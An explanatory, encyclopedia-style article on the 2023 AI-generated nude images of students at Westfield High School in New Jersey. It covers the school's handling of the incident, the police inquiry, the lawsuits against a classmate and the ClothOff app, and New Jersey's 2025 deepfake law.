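# AI-generated nude images of students at Westfield High School, New Jersey (2023)

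## The images and the school's response

Westfield High School is a public school in an affluent New Jersey town outside New York City. On Friday, October 20, 2023, tenth-grade girls there told administrators that boys in their class had used artificial intelligence to make pornographic images of them. The principal wrote to parents the same day. One of the girls, 14-year-old Francesca Mani, and her mother, Dorota, soon began speaking publicly about it. Most public information about the school's conduct comes from the two of them, a classmate's lawsuit and the district's few short statements.

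The images were deepfakes, which are images, videos or recordings made or altered with AI to seem to show a real person doing or saying something that did not happen. Boys in several states have made such pictures with nudify apps, which are websites, apps or chat bots that turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic fake nude. The software keeps the girl's real face and generates the body. Ben Colman, who runs the detection company Reality Defender, told The Wall Street Journal for *Fake Nudes of Real Students Cause an Uproar at a New Jersey High School* (2023) that making such images took a cluster of computers a few years earlier and now takes only a phone.

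Nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) means nude or sexual images made or shared without the consent of the person shown. EdCal's *Survey*, an article for California school administrators, explains that the term covers both real and AI-made pictures. Sexually explicit images of minors are child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which US statutes call "child pornography." In March 2024 the FBI warned that the law against distributing CSAM also applies to realistic AI images of identifiable minors engaging in sexually explicit conduct, according to *Teen Girls Confront an Epidemic of Deepfake Nudes in Schools* (Singer, 2024). New Jersey law also requires schools to investigate and report on student misconduct classed as harassment, intimidation and bullying (HIB).

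### From the summer to October 20

The most detailed account of how the images were made is alleged in a lawsuit that one of the girls and her family filed against a boy and his parents. The Manis are not part of that suit. According to the court documents that Singer describes, the boy asked in the summer of 2023 to connect with the girl's private Instagram account. She accepted, and he copied photographs of her and several other girls from their social media accounts. He then used an AI app to make explicit, identifiable images of them and shared these in a Snapchat group. A district spokesperson confirmed the general timing, telling CBS News for *New Jersey high school students accused of making AI-generated pornographic images* that the incident happened over the summer and that administrators heard of it on October 20.

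Some boys knew about the images for at least some weeks before the girls did. One mother told The Wall Street Journal that her daughter had noticed sophomore boys whispering and acting oddly on Monday, October 16. According to the Journal, a boy explained the whispering to some of the girls on October 20, and girls then went to administrators. Yané (2023) reported in *Officials* that Francesca Mani gave the local station News 12 a slightly different account, in which a boy let it slip to one girl and the news spread the next day.

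Dorota Mani said that neither the girls nor any school employee ever saw the pictures, according to Forbes' *Teen Boys Deepfaked Her Daughter. Then The School Made It Worse* (2024). Parents who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, including two of the four who had filed police reports, had not seen them either. The police had not seen them, according to a person familiar with the investigation. The district declined to say whether staff had reviewed any images.

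A counselor told Francesca on October 20 that four boys had admitted seeing a fake image of her, her mother told Forbes. The plaintiff in the lawsuit also alleges that an assistant principal told her mother that a student, questioned in the office, had confirmed seeing a nude picture of her. The boys' statements are decent evidence that the images existed, though they reached the public secondhand. They provide little evidence of how many images there were, exactly what they showed or who kept copies, and press accounts differ on these points.

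Sources differ on how many girls the images depicted. Yané reports that seven were positively identified and, citing Francesca Mani, that there were possibly more than 30. One day later, Johnson (2023) stated in *Call for action at Westfield High School*, a report for the New York station WABC, that there were at least 30, without giving a source. The district would not release a figure. Seven is the safer number because it seems to count girls whom boys had recognized in the images, while 30 is an estimate by a student who had not seen them.

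Johnson also reported that the images were posted on a website. The more detailed accounts all describe them spreading through private channels, whether group chats (The Wall Street Journal), a Snapchat group (the court documents) or self-deleting Snapchat messages (Forbes). The station may have confused the place where the images circulated with the tool used to make them, which students described as an AI-powered website. Accounts also differ on how many people made the images. The lawsuit concerns one boy, the principal wrote of "some of our students," and Dorota Mani maintains that several boys took part and that the school pursued only one.

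### What the school did

Administrators began by calling students in for questioning, and the Manis' best-known complaint is about how they did it. Dorota Mani testified under oath on March 12, 2024, that the school announced the girls' names over the intercom but removed the boys from class discreetly (U.S. House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, *Addressing Real Harm Done by Deepfakes*, 2024). She also said that one boy's name was announced, a detail missing from the accounts by Singer and Forbes. This softens the contrast somewhat, but the whole grade was talking about fake nudes that day, so announcing a list of girls' names told everyone who was in them. The district did not address the intercom in the statements that the press quoted.

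The principal, Mary Asfendis, sent her email that same Friday, and CBS News published the text. She began by describing "a situation that resulted in widespread misinformation." That phrase fits poorly with the rest of the email, in which she called the matter very serious and told parents that students had reported pornographic images made from original photos. She wrote that the school believed any such images had been deleted and were not circulating. She promised to inform the families of the students involved before the weekend. She had also alerted the police, and she advised parents who thought their child was the victim of a crime to file a report.

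Dorota Mani objected that administrators vouched for the deletion of pictures they had never seen and offered no proof. Her objection is partly fair. School staff have good reason not to look at sexual images of students, and some principals now train teachers to report such material without viewing it. But a school that has not seen the images, and does not know how many there were, can only repeat what students tell it about deletion. Asfendis did qualify his statement with "we believe," but that could give little comfort to parents who worried that the pictures might surface years later.

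Asfendis wrote that the school had made counseling available to all affected students, and the district later added that it had provided group counseling to the sophomore class. Dorota Mani testified that Francesca asked for a counselor while the vice principal was questioning her and that the school refused, though she also said in the same hearing that a counselor and the vice principal together had told Francesca she was a victim. According to Forbes, Francesca had asked for a female counselor. This may explain the conflicting accounts, since the school could have refused that request while still offering counseling in general. Francesca said that some girls at the group session were uncomfortable attending school with someone they believed had made and shared the images.

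The only figures on punishment come from Dorota Mani. She told Congress that a single boy received a one-day suspension; Singer reports her saying that administrators had told her it was one or two days. The Manis told Yané that the suspended student was back at school by November 2, less than two weeks after the discovery. In a statement submitted to the US Senate a year later, Mani (2024) wrote that the boys were still attending classes and representing the school in sports, and that the school had repeatedly excused itself by citing the lack of state and federal laws. If the school did give that excuse, it was a weak one, because a school can suspend a student for breaking its own code of conduct whether or not he has committed a crime.

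The district cited confidentiality in response to nearly all of this. Its spokesperson told Forbes that she could not discuss how many students were involved or what discipline they faced, and that the high school had immediately investigated under the Student Code of Conduct. At a school board meeting on November 21, 2023, parents asked for a new bullying policy and harsher penalties, and one resident complained that the town had become a laughingstock, as Moen (2023) reported in *Residents Ask for Westfield's DEI to Combat Anti-Semitism*. Superintendent Raymond González replied that the district could not be as transparent as people wanted without compromising the anonymity of the students involved.

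Student privacy limits what a district may tell a newspaper or a public meeting. It is a much weaker explanation for why the families themselves heard so little, because New Jersey's bullying law gives the parents of the students involved a right to certain findings.

### The bullying complaint

That law is the Anti-Bullying Bill of Rights Act, and every district must have a policy that carries it out. The New Jersey Department of Education's *Model Policy and Guidance for Prohibiting Harassment, Intimidation and Bullying* (2022) is the state's template. As another New Jersey district's *HIB Frequently Asked Questions* explains to parents, harassment, intimidation and bullying (HIB) includes any gesture, any written, verbal or physical act and any electronic communication, in one incident or several, that people would reasonably perceive as motivated by a characteristic such as race, religion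 or gender. The conduct must also disrupt the school or interfere with other students' rights, and do harm of a kind the statute lists.

Yané reported in November 2023 that the state's HIB program did not address nonconsensual AI pornography. The program did not mention it by name, but fake nudes of girls, sent by phone, fit the statute's terms "any electronic communication" and "gender" fairly easily. The statute is harder to apply to the boys because they acted in the summer and away from school, but it does cover off-campus conduct that disrupts the school, and Asfendis had written that the incident was disrupting the school day. For ordinary discipline, a school board may separately extend its code of conduct to behavior away from school grounds, according to the New Jersey Department of Education's *Student Conduct*.

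The principal must open an investigation within one school day of a report, and the school's anti-bullying specialist must finish it within ten school days of the written report. The results go to the superintendent within two school days and to the board at its next meeting. Within five school days after that, the district must give the parents of the students involved written information on the nature of the investigation, whether the district found evidence of harassment, intimidation or bullying, and whether it imposed discipline or provided services.

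Dorota Mani told the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability that she had submitted a HIB report in November 2023, that an outcome was due within ten days, and that she was still waiting. The ten-day deadline applies to the investigation, and the letter to parents is due later, but this doesn't affect her complaint. Even if she had filed on the last day of November, the school would have had to finish the investigation by mid-December, in time for the December 19 board meeting, and send the family a letter by early January. As of March, according to Mani, the principal's latest response was that she needed more time. The law leaves little room for such a delay, since a specialist who is still waiting for information is supposed to report on schedule and amend the report later.

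Other parents had also filed harassment complaints. Singer recounts that at a board meeting in late March 2024, Dorota Mani said the high school had still not given parents an official report and accused the district of making the incident "vanish into thin air." The police inquiry, which ended in January without charges, might explain part of the delay, but the district did not say so in its published replies. It referred instead to its code-of-conduct investigation, a separate procedure with no comparable duty to inform the victims' parents.

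### What Westfield's policy covers now

The Manis wanted an AI policy as much as a ruling on their own case. Francesca argued that such a policy would have protected students like her. Her mother's lawyers drafted one and sent it to the Westfield board. In March 2024 Dorota Mani testified that the board had not acted on it, and that the existing code still mentioned Walkmans, pagers and beepers but not AI. González replied, as he had the previous autumn, that the district was educating students and establishing clear guidelines. He also told CBS News that the district had safeguards to prevent such incidents on its network and school-issued devices. Those safeguards would not have helped if the boy used his own phone and Snapchat account.

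Three months after the hearing, the board revised both the HIB policy and the student code of conduct for the 2024–25 school year, according to Westfield Public Schools' newsletter, *June 2024* (2024). The definition of cyberbullying now expressly includes AI technology. The code allows discipline for misusing AI in sexual misconduct or harassment, in cheating, and in creating, possessing or distributing obscene or pornographic material. Because the code covers possession, it reaches the boys who received and kept an image as well as the one who made it. A general position statement on AI for teachers, students and parents was still in preparation that summer. The high school's page for students, Westfield Public Schools' *Student Support*, warns that acts of HIB will bring sanctions under the policies on suspension, expulsion and conduct.

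The district did not credit the Manis, and wrote only that it had seen "the damaging effects of the misuse of AI" during the year. But the revision includes much of what they and other parents had asked for since November. The old wording may not have limited the school's response in October 2023, because the HIB definition was already broad and a principal could punish sexual harassment under a code that didn't mention AI.

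### Beverly Hills, Issaquah and Radnor

Dorota Mani's favorite comparison for Westfield's response was with Beverly Hills, California. In February 2024 administrators at Beverly Vista Middle School learned that eighth-grade boys had made explicit AI images of 12- and 13-year-old classmates. They called the police and quickly wrote to all the district's parents, staff, and middle and high school students under the subject line "Appalling Misuse of Artificial Intelligence." They warned that anyone who created, spread or possessed such images risked expulsion. Two weeks later the school board approved expelling five students. Superintendent Michael Bregy told Singer that he wanted to set a national precedent.

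Beverly Hills also invoked confidentiality. The district would not confirm that the five expelled students were the five who had made the images, because California's education code forbade it. But it spoke bluntly about the conduct without discussing individual students, and Westfield could have done the same. Whether expulsion is the right penalty for a 13- or 14-year-old is a separate question. The Wall Street Journal reported that Westfield parents disagreed about punishment in a local Facebook group, where some wanted it to be harsh and others saw a youthful transgression to forgive.

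Westfield did better than some other schools by notifying the police on the first day. At Issaquah High School near Seattle, in the same autumn, parents complained about explicit AI images of their daughters, who were 14 and 15. A detective asked an assistant principal why the school had not reported the images to the police, and she asked what she was supposed to report. The detective told her that the law requires schools to report sexual abuse, including possible CSAM, and the school then notified Child Protective Services. Singer took this exchange from the police report. The district maintained that it had made the notification "out of an abundance of caution" and that, on its lawyers' advice, it had no duty to report fake images to the police. The disagreement is over whether a fake image of a real child counts as abuse of that child. Pennsylvania legislators have since defined AI-generated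 explicit images of minors as CSAM and moved to require school staff to report them as child abuse.

The Radnor school district, outside Philadelphia, had a dispute very similar to Westfield's. In December 2025, freshman girls there learned that a male classmate had used AI to make sexual videos of them. Police found no videos but charged him with harassment. Parents objected that officers had not subpoenaed the social media companies or the app the boy admitted using. In January, the district told families that a student had made images of classmates that "move and dance" and that police had no evidence of anything inappropriate. The girls' parents saw this as an attempt to play the matter down, much as the Manis had seen the word "misinformation."

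In April 2026 Radnor's school board banned the use of AI to create, modify, distribute or solicit sexualized content about another person without consent, and classed it as sexual harassment. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Radnor school district has banned 'nonconsensual use of generative AI'* reports that the district says it has limited authority over what students do off campus. The district had not yet made public the regulation that would set out when it would step in. The Westfield case showed that students can make these images at home during the holidays, so a ban that applied only at school would miss many of them.

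### How prepared schools are

Schools cannot count these incidents well because most happen out of adults' sight. The best-known figures come from a nationally representative survey about the 2023–24 school year by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit that works on online civil liberties. Forty percent of students and 29 percent of teachers knew of a deepfake of someone connected with their school, according to *Students Are Sharing Sexually Explicit 'Deepfakes.' Are Schools Prepared?* (Langreo, 2024). Those deepfakes were not necessarily sexual. *How One State's Schools Are Updating Policies to Fight AI Deepfakes* (Banerji, 2026) reports that 15 percent of students knew of a sexually explicit one. These percentages are a poor guide to the number of victims, because hundreds of students may have heard of the same case. The gap between students and teachers fits what happened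 in Westfield, where boys knew about the images well before any adult did.

The tools have spread. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which runs the national tip line for child sexual exploitation, counted 4,700 reports of AI-generated material in 2023 and 440,000 in the first half of 2025, according to Education Week (2025). Those figures cover all such material reported to the center, not only images students make of one another.

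More schools now have rules. Illinois amended its school law in July 2025 to treat AI deepfakes as cyberbullying and gave schools until July 1, 2026 to update their policies. Kristin Woelfel, a policy counsel at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Banerji that penalties are not enough. She said a good policy also names the adults a student can report to, provides support for the victim and lists services that can get images taken down, because the first reaction a student gets can shape how she recovers. By comparison, the changes Westfield announced in 2024 deal with definitions and discipline, while the Manis' complaints about October 20 were largely about the first reaction, including the intercom, the refused counselor and the unanswered messages. One Illinois principal has since put a single associate principal in charge of such reports so that someone can act on them quickly,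 according to Education Week (2026).

School staff's knowledge of deepfakes has not kept up with school rules. Three years after the girls in Westfield went to their administrators, Banerji (2026) reported in *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared* that many educators were still not well versed in the risk of deepfakes, which now threatens teachers as well as students, according to survey data from the EdWeek Research Center.

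## The police inquiry and the lawsuits

On January 24, 2024, three months after the school alerted them, the Westfield police told one of the girls' families that they could not pursue charges at that time. According to the family's later lawsuit, quoted in TAPinto's *Lawsuit Criticizes Lack of Charges in Westfield Fake Nude Pix Case* (2024), the police said that they could not use the facts the school had gathered, and that the accused boy and other potential witnesses had failed to cooperate, speak to officers or give them access to their devices.

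In November 2023, Police Chief Christopher Battiloro and Mayor Shelley Brindle said publicly that a court would not admit interviews that school administrators had held with students without a parent or lawyer present. Battiloro added that police often need statements from victims and witnesses to establish probable cause, which means reasonable grounds to believe that a particular person committed a crime.

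Dorota Mani gave a different account of those interviews. She told Forbes she understood from the police that officers were present when the school questioned the boys, and that the boys' parents were not. Brindle and Battiloro mentioned only administrators. Mani's account is secondhand, and the police did not answer Forbes' questions. The difference matters because courts scrutinize a child's statement to the police much more closely than one to a vice principal.

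Forbes cites a 2000 New Jersey Supreme Court ruling on this point, *State v. Presha*. The court held that if a child under 14 makes a statement in police custody without a parent present, prosecutors cannot use it unless the parent is truly unavailable. For older minors, a judge considers all the circumstances and gives a parent's absence great weight, but can still admit the statement. Press accounts do not give the boys' ages, but they were in tenth grade, where most students are 15 or 16, and the girl who sued was 15, so the automatic ban almost certainly did not apply to the boys. If officers did sit in, a prosecutor would have had a difficult but not hopeless argument for using the boys' statements. If they did not, the ruling has little to do with the case, since it concerns police custody.

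The larger problem was probably that nobody would repeat to an officer what he had told the school. Police can search a phone without its owner's consent if they have a warrant, but a warrant requires probable cause. The accounts by TAPinto and Forbes mention no application for one. The family complained in the lawsuit that the police therefore never found out how far the pictures had spread or made sure the boys had deleted them. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children was helping the Manis check whether any had circulated further online, according to The Guardian's *‘Staying silent?* (2024).

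The words "at that time" meant the police could still reopen the matter. In 2026 the radio station New Jersey 101.5 reported that none of the boys had faced criminal charges.

### Whether the law covered the images

On January 24, the police gave the other family two reasons for the lack of charges, both about evidence. The usual explanation, however, is that no law applied. The Guardian wrote that the Manis were disappointed because "no laws existed," and Rothauser (2025), in *In The World Of Deepfake Porn, Tech Moves Faster Than Law*, wrote that they had found no relevant law.

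Shane Vogt, the Florida trial lawyer who represents that family, says his own research convinced him that existing statutes, particularly federal ones, covered such cases. He told Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, that state law enforcement and others had at first said current laws did not.

He has a good case on images of minors. Since 1996 the federal definition of child pornography has included pictures altered so that an identifiable minor appears to be engaging in sexually explicit conduct. The definition applies whether the person used scissors, Photoshop or a nudify app, and even if nobody publishes the picture. Law professor Yelderman explains in Chicago-Kent's *Undressing the Law* that any pornographic depiction of a real, identifiable minor is illegal, whether the image is genuine or morphed.

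Nudity alone, however, does not count as sexually explicit conduct under the statute. The statute's list of such conduct includes the "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals or pubic area, and judges and juries look at an image to decide whether it meets that test. Yelderman doubts that fake bikini pictures of minors would qualify. A graphic fake nude is much more likely to, especially if someone made it for sexual purposes, but a picture that showed only a girl's breasts might not. The Westfield police had not seen the images, so they could not settle even the legal question of whether the images met the test.

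Town police mostly enforce state law, and New Jersey had no offense written for deepfakes until 2025. Federal prosecutors leave most juvenile cases to the states and must certify a special reason before they take one. Florida already had a specific law in December 2023, when police there arrested two middle school students accused of making similar pictures. The students faced felony charges under that law, which prohibits sharing an "altered sexual depiction" of someone without consent, according to Forbes.

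Most of the people who have taken a position on this had something to gain from it. Vogt and San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, were suing under the old laws, while the Manis were campaigning for new ones. In his *Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2024), Chiu asserted that the operators of several nudify sites were already breaking state and federal law. The lawyers and policymakers who spoke to Axios for *Arizona women's deepfake lawsuit targets AI porn industry* (2026) claimed more modestly that existing laws do not do enough to stop people from making such images. That claim is compatible with Vogt's view, and it is strongest for adults, whom the child pornography statutes do not protect.

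The claim that "no laws existed" is wrong about federal law, but roughly right about New Jersey law if it means that the state had no law written specifically for such images. A clearer state offense might have helped the police show probable cause for a warrant, because they would not have had to argue about what counts as lascivious, but it would not have made any of the boys talk.

### The suit against a classmate

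On February 2, 2024, one of the girls, "Jane Doe," and her parents sued a classmate in federal court in New Jersey (Moen, 2024, *Student Files Federal Suit After AI Image Manipulation*). Her lawyer, Vogt, told Indicator that at first she just wanted to find out what had happened and which images the boys had used. A civil plaintiff can demand documents and sworn testimony from the other side, and has to prove only that her account is more likely true than not.

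Doe argues that the boy distributed child pornography and broke other state and federal laws by sharing the images. She and her parents asked for legal fees and either compensation for their actual losses or liquidated damages of $150,000 for each time the images were shared. Liquidated damages are fixed in advance by statute, and a plaintiff can claim them without proving the size of the loss.

Two federal statutes let victims sue for $150,000. One allows victims of child pornography crimes to sue the offender. The other, 15 U.S.C. § 6851, took effect in October 2022 and allows people to sue anyone who discloses an intimate image of them without consent. A plaintiff in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas sued under § 6851 over real pictures and videos. It is less clear whether § 6851 covers fakes, because it applies to images that show the intimate parts of an identifiable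 person, and a defendant could argue that the body in a deepfake is not the plaintiff's. That argument is not available under the child pornography statutes, which expressly include altered images.

Section 6851 allows a plaintiff $150,000 in an action and does not explicitly provide for multiplying that sum by the number of disclosures. The family would have to persuade a judge to read the law as allowing $150,000 for each time the boy shared the pictures, which would come to $1.5 million if he shared them ten times. They would also have to prove how many times he did so, which nobody outside the Snapchat group seems to know.

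In mid-February a judge granted Doe a temporary restraining order, a short-term order meant to prevent harm while a case gets under way. It barred the boy from viewing, showing or sharing any of the nude images, revealing who Doe and her family were, or deleting, destroying, hiding or modifying any data on his phone, computer or other devices. The principal had cited deletion to reassure parents, but it could also remove evidence for the lawsuit, since the files and messages on those devices could show what the boy had made and who had received it. The order came almost four months after the school's questioning, so anyone who wanted to erase something had already had plenty of time.

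The suit then met much the same silence as the police inquiry had. The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to give testimony that could incriminate them, including in civil cases. Vogt said that because some of Doe's claims were under the federal child pornography statutes, people invoked that right, and it became extremely difficult to get information from anybody. The statutes that most clearly cover the images therefore also give witnesses the strongest reason to stay silent. A civil jury may hold a defendant's silence against him, which could help Doe win damages but would not help her learn which pictures existed or who still had copies.

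Confidentiality protections limit what Vogt can say about the case. According to midian182's *Teen sues ClothOff developer over fake nude images*, which is based on Wall Street Journal reporting, the suit was still pending in October 2025. No judgment or settlement had become public by then.

Doe and her parents criticized the police but did not sue any public official or agency. By contrast, students and parents in Pennsylvania are suing a private school where AI-made nudes began circulating in November 2023, according to *Pa. school sued over deepfake nude images of students* (O'Brien, 2026).

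The Manis joined neither this suit nor Doe's later one against the app's makers. Dorota Mani told TAPinto that "the legal (lawsuit) route was never really my thing" and that she did not think litigation was the best solution, but she wanted the criminal justice system involved in some form. She said that teenagers will make mistakes and that the boys should be accountable, but that prosecutors and police should decide how accountable.

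### The suit against ClothOff

In October 2025 Doe, by then 17, and her parents filed a second federal suit in New Jersey, against the alleged operators of the nudify app ClothOff. Vogt brought it with the Media Freedom and Information Access Clinic at Yale Law School. He told Indicator that, beyond representing his client, he was also trying to shut down a group of tools that have victimized thousands of people.

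The main defendant is AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd., a company registered in the British Virgin Islands. The suit also names Alaiksandr Babichau and Dasha Babicheva, siblings from Minsk, Belarus, and alleges that they developed and run ClothOff. A six-month Guardian investigation had linked them to the app and traced it to Belarus and Russia.

Another investigation, Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024), had followed the app's websites and business records. It showed that ClothOff shared page designs, servers and company names with three similar services, and that the network disguised its payments to evade payment processors' rules. ClothOff's supposed chief executive, who had given an interview to a blog, had an AI-generated face. Bellingcat found links to companies in several countries and to a Russian businessman in Spain,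 who did not respond to its questions. The two investigations do not necessarily conflict, since one person can write the software while another handles the money, but they show how hard it may be for Doe to prove who was in charge.

Users could reach ClothOff through bots on the messaging app Telegram. Telegram is a "nominal defendant," meaning that the plaintiff joined it so that the court's orders can bind it, without accusing it of the wrong. Telegram said that clothes-removing tools violate its terms and that it removes them when it finds them. midian182 reported that ClothOff was no longer on the platform.

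The plaintiffs' central complaint, according to Mealey's' *Minor Sues Over ClothOff AI That Turns Images Into 'Hyperrealistic' Porn* (2025), is that the defendants offer a tool that can render nearly anyone nude but lacks the safeguards needed to prevent CSAM and NCII. Vogt also relies on product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products. ClothOff advertised itself as a way to "undress anyone," so a customer who undressed a classmate was using it as advertised. That weakens the obvious defense, that a maker should not be liable for what customers do with a neutral tool, and it weakens ClothOff's comparison of itself to Photoshop. ClothOff also generates the picture itself, which makes it easier to argue that its operators produce CSAM rather than merely supply the means.

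The plaintiffs also cite Spain, where they say ClothOff users made sexual images of 21 girls aged 11 to 17 in September 2023. This supports their argument for shutting the service down. It is weaker evidence that the operators knew of the danger when a boy in Westfield used a nudify app, because he used it that summer, before the incident in Spain.

ClothOff denies nearly all of this. According to Indicator, it told Fox News that making CSAM with its service is "technically impossible" and that it blocks attempts to generate images of minors or of people who have not consented. The consent claim is hard to believe, since an app that receives only a photograph cannot determine whether the person in it consented. The company has also said it saves no data. In 2024 it told The Guardian that its tool had not made the Westfield images and suggested that a competitor's had, but offered no evidence.

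In the 2024 suit, Doe's lawyers said only that the boy had possibly or probably used ClothOff, while in 2025 they alleged it outright. They may have learned something in between that they cannot discuss. If ClothOff really keeps no records, the best proof that he used the app would be on his devices or in his testimony.

Doe wants the court to order the company to destroy all its nude images of children and of adults who did not consent, stop training AI on them, and take the website and the tool offline. She also seeks damages for emotional harm and loss of privacy, and says she lives in "constant fear" that the fake picture of her is online. She alleges that several other nudify apps run on ClothOff's software, which her lawyers may be able to confirm by obtaining company records through the suit. If she is right, closing ClothOff might disable the other apps too.

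Her lawyers must first serve the defendants, meaning formally deliver the lawsuit to them, which Indicator considers the biggest obstacle. Federal rules let a judge approve unusual methods such as email if no international agreement forbids them, but courts disagree about whether the Hague Service Convention forbids email. In *Amazon.com Inc. v. Parkhomenko* (2024), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington found that the convention does not rule out emailing defendants in Ukraine and Belarus. The Fashion Law's *A U.S. Court Just Made It Harder to Sue China-Based Counterfeiters* reports that in December 2025 a federal appeals court in New York held that the convention does not permit email service where it applies. Neither ruling binds a judge in New Jersey. The convention also does not apply when a defendant's address is unknown, which could help her lawyers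 serve people who hide where they live.

If the defendants receive the papers and ignore them, Doe can ask for a default judgment. Courts in Minsk might well not enforce one, but American companies that provide services to the site would find it harder to disregard. In the latest report on the suit, from 2026, New Jersey 101.5 described the family as still fighting in court and mentioned no ruling.

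San Francisco's case against other nudify operators gives some idea of what Doe can expect. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) reports that one company, Briver LLC, accepted a permanent ban on running such sites and paid $100,000 in penalties. City Attorney Chiu later said in Indicator's *San Francisco's City Attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* that his office had served eight defendants, settled with two and expected default judgments against at least three more, including Itai Tech, which Bellingcat had found listed as the owner on older versions of ClothOff sites. Eleven of the websites Chiu first targeted had shut down, at least in California.

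The publicity did little harm to ClothOff. Its main site had 1.98 million visits in October 2025, the month Doe sued, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025). That was more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025.

Some newer plaintiffs have sued companies that are much easier to find. Three teenagers in Tennessee began a class action over AI-made sexual images, and by July 2026 the defendants were SpaceXAI and Stability AI, according to WHYY's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*. The teenagers allege that the app used to make the images of them relied on Stability AI's image generator.

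## New Jersey's deepfake law

On April 2, 2025, Governor Phil Murphy signed a law that makes it a crime in New Jersey to create or share a deepfake in order to commit another offense. Victims can also sue under the law. Francesca Mani stood with Murphy at the signing. She and her mother had campaigned for a state law since November 2023, but legislators had begun work on one before the girls at Westfield High School learned of the images.

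### From the first bills to the signing

New Jersey passed the country's first law against revenge porn in 2004, according to Stonefelt (2026), in *Better Than Revenge*. In March 2023, State Senator Kristin Corrado, a Republican, introduced a bill against deepfake pornography. She told Hadero (2023), in *AI-generated nude images of teen girls spur families to push for protections*, that she had read about people getting around revenge porn laws by making deepfakes of their former partners.

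Assembly Majority Leader Louis Greenwald, a Democrat, was working on a different set of bills, mainly about elections. One would make it a crime to use deepfakes to help commit offenses such as extortion or harassment, according to *Package of deepfake regulations gets first legislative hearing* (Fox, 2023). The Assembly passed it on June 30, 2023. The bill's text, in LegiScan's *NJ A5511* (2023), had the same $30,000 fine and $1,000 minimum damages as the later law, and nearly the same definition of a deepfake.

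After the images surfaced, the Manis and several other Westfield families contacted State Senator Jon Bramnick, a Republican who represents the town, according to Moen (2023), in *Westfield Student Leads The Charge For Legislative Change*. Bramnick spoke with several of the girls and their parents, then joined Corrado's bill as a sponsor. That bill was tougher on fake nudes of minors than the eventual law. It would have punished distributing, possessing or storing deepfake pornography of a child as severely as other child pornography offenses, according to Insider NJ's *Senator Bramnick Joins Corrado Bill to Prohibit Deepfake Pornography*. Corrado told Hadero in December 2023 that the bill had languished for months but that the attention to Westfield gave it a good chance of passing.

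Corrado and Bramnick reintroduced their bill in January 2024, but it died in the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to LegiScan's *NJ S976* (2024). The bill that passed was a revision of Greenwald's, which he and two other Assembly Democrats introduced that February. Corrado and Bramnick both sponsored the Senate version, according to LegiScan's *NJ S2544* (2024). The Assembly passed the bill 60–14 in June 2024, and the Senate passed it in January 2025 with no votes against. Murphy, who had spoken with the Manis in September 2024, sent it back with a list of changes in March 2025, and both houses accepted them within a week.

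New Jersey Governor's Office's *Governor Murphy Signs Bipartisan Legislation Establishing Civil and Criminal Penalties* (2025) said that Francesca's advocacy had "inspired partly" the legislation. That is more accurate than StateScoop's *New Jersey passes law criminalizing deepfakes*, which called the Westfield incident the bill's "catalyst," because the bill's main provisions had already passed one house before the Manis knew about the pictures. The Manis helped win over one sponsor and kept the subject in the news for 17 months, which may well have improved the bill's chances. At the signing, Francesca said she had replied "Then I'll bring you a law" when the school told her that there were no AI laws, according to New Jersey Monitor's *New Jersey governor signs bill criminalizing deepfakes* (2025).

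### What the law prohibits

The statute, New Jersey Legislature's *Chapter 40*, defines "deceptive audio or visual media" as a recording, image or forged document that a reasonable person would take for a realistic depiction of someone saying, doing or writing something they did not. Its production must also have depended substantially on technical means, which excludes human impersonation. The definition does not mention nudity, and it covers a faked speech by a politician as well as a fake nude.

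Making a deepfake without "license or privilege" is a third-degree crime if the maker does so to attempt or further another crime or offense. It is also a crime if the maker knows that someone else will use the deepfake for such a purpose. The statute's examples of other offenses include child endangerment, harassment, cyber-harassment and hazing. Making an image can therefore be a crime even if nobody shares it, but the prosecutor must prove the criminal purpose or knowledge.

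The same rule applies to people who share, use or solicit a deepfake. Soliciting includes asking someone to make one, so a student who asked a friend for a picture could be as guilty as the friend. Someone who knowingly or recklessly shares a deepfake without a criminal purpose can still commit a fourth-degree crime if its creator broke the law by making it. Keeping a copy is not an offense under this statute.

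A third-degree crime in New Jersey normally carries three to five years in prison and a fine of up to $15,000, according to the sponsors' statement in the New Jersey State Law Library's *Legislative History Checklist* (2025). The deepfake law raises the maximum fine to $30,000. A judge who sentences someone for a third-degree deepfake crime and for the offense it furthered must make the sentences consecutive.

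Victims can sue in the state's Superior Court whether or not anyone has been convicted. They can recover legal fees and their actual losses, with a minimum of $1,000 in liquidated damages for each knowing or reckless violation. Punitive damages require proof of willful disregard of the law. The court can also issue orders, possibly including one to delete the images.

The law exempts content that a reasonable viewer would understand as criticism, satire, parody, news, teaching or research, and anything such a viewer would not believe to be authentic. People may also give a deepfake to the police, or to a school administrator, lawyer or relative to report a possible violation. Internet services and AI developers are exempt as long as federal law does not treat them as the publisher or creator of the content. A nudify app might not be exempt because it generates the picture itself. But only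 a "natural person" can be charged or sued under the law, so Doe could not have used it against the company behind ClothOff, only against individuals who run it.

### Free speech objections

Because the law covers far more than sexual images, the early objections were mostly about speech in general. At a committee hearing in June 2023, two Republican members, Vicky Flynn and Bob Auth, abstained on Greenwald's crime bill. Flynn did not want the government deciding which speech is a deepfake, and Auth worried that courts might strike down the companion bill on election deepfakes. The committee's Democratic chairman, Raj Mukherji, replied that the bills were a "work in progress."

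Joe Johnson, a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union of New Jersey, told Hadero that existing cyber-harassment laws could deal with some abusive deepfakes and that any new bill must not be overbroad. Those laws work well against someone who sends a fake picture to torment the person in it, but harassment is hard to prove against boys who pass pictures around and never mean the girls to find out.

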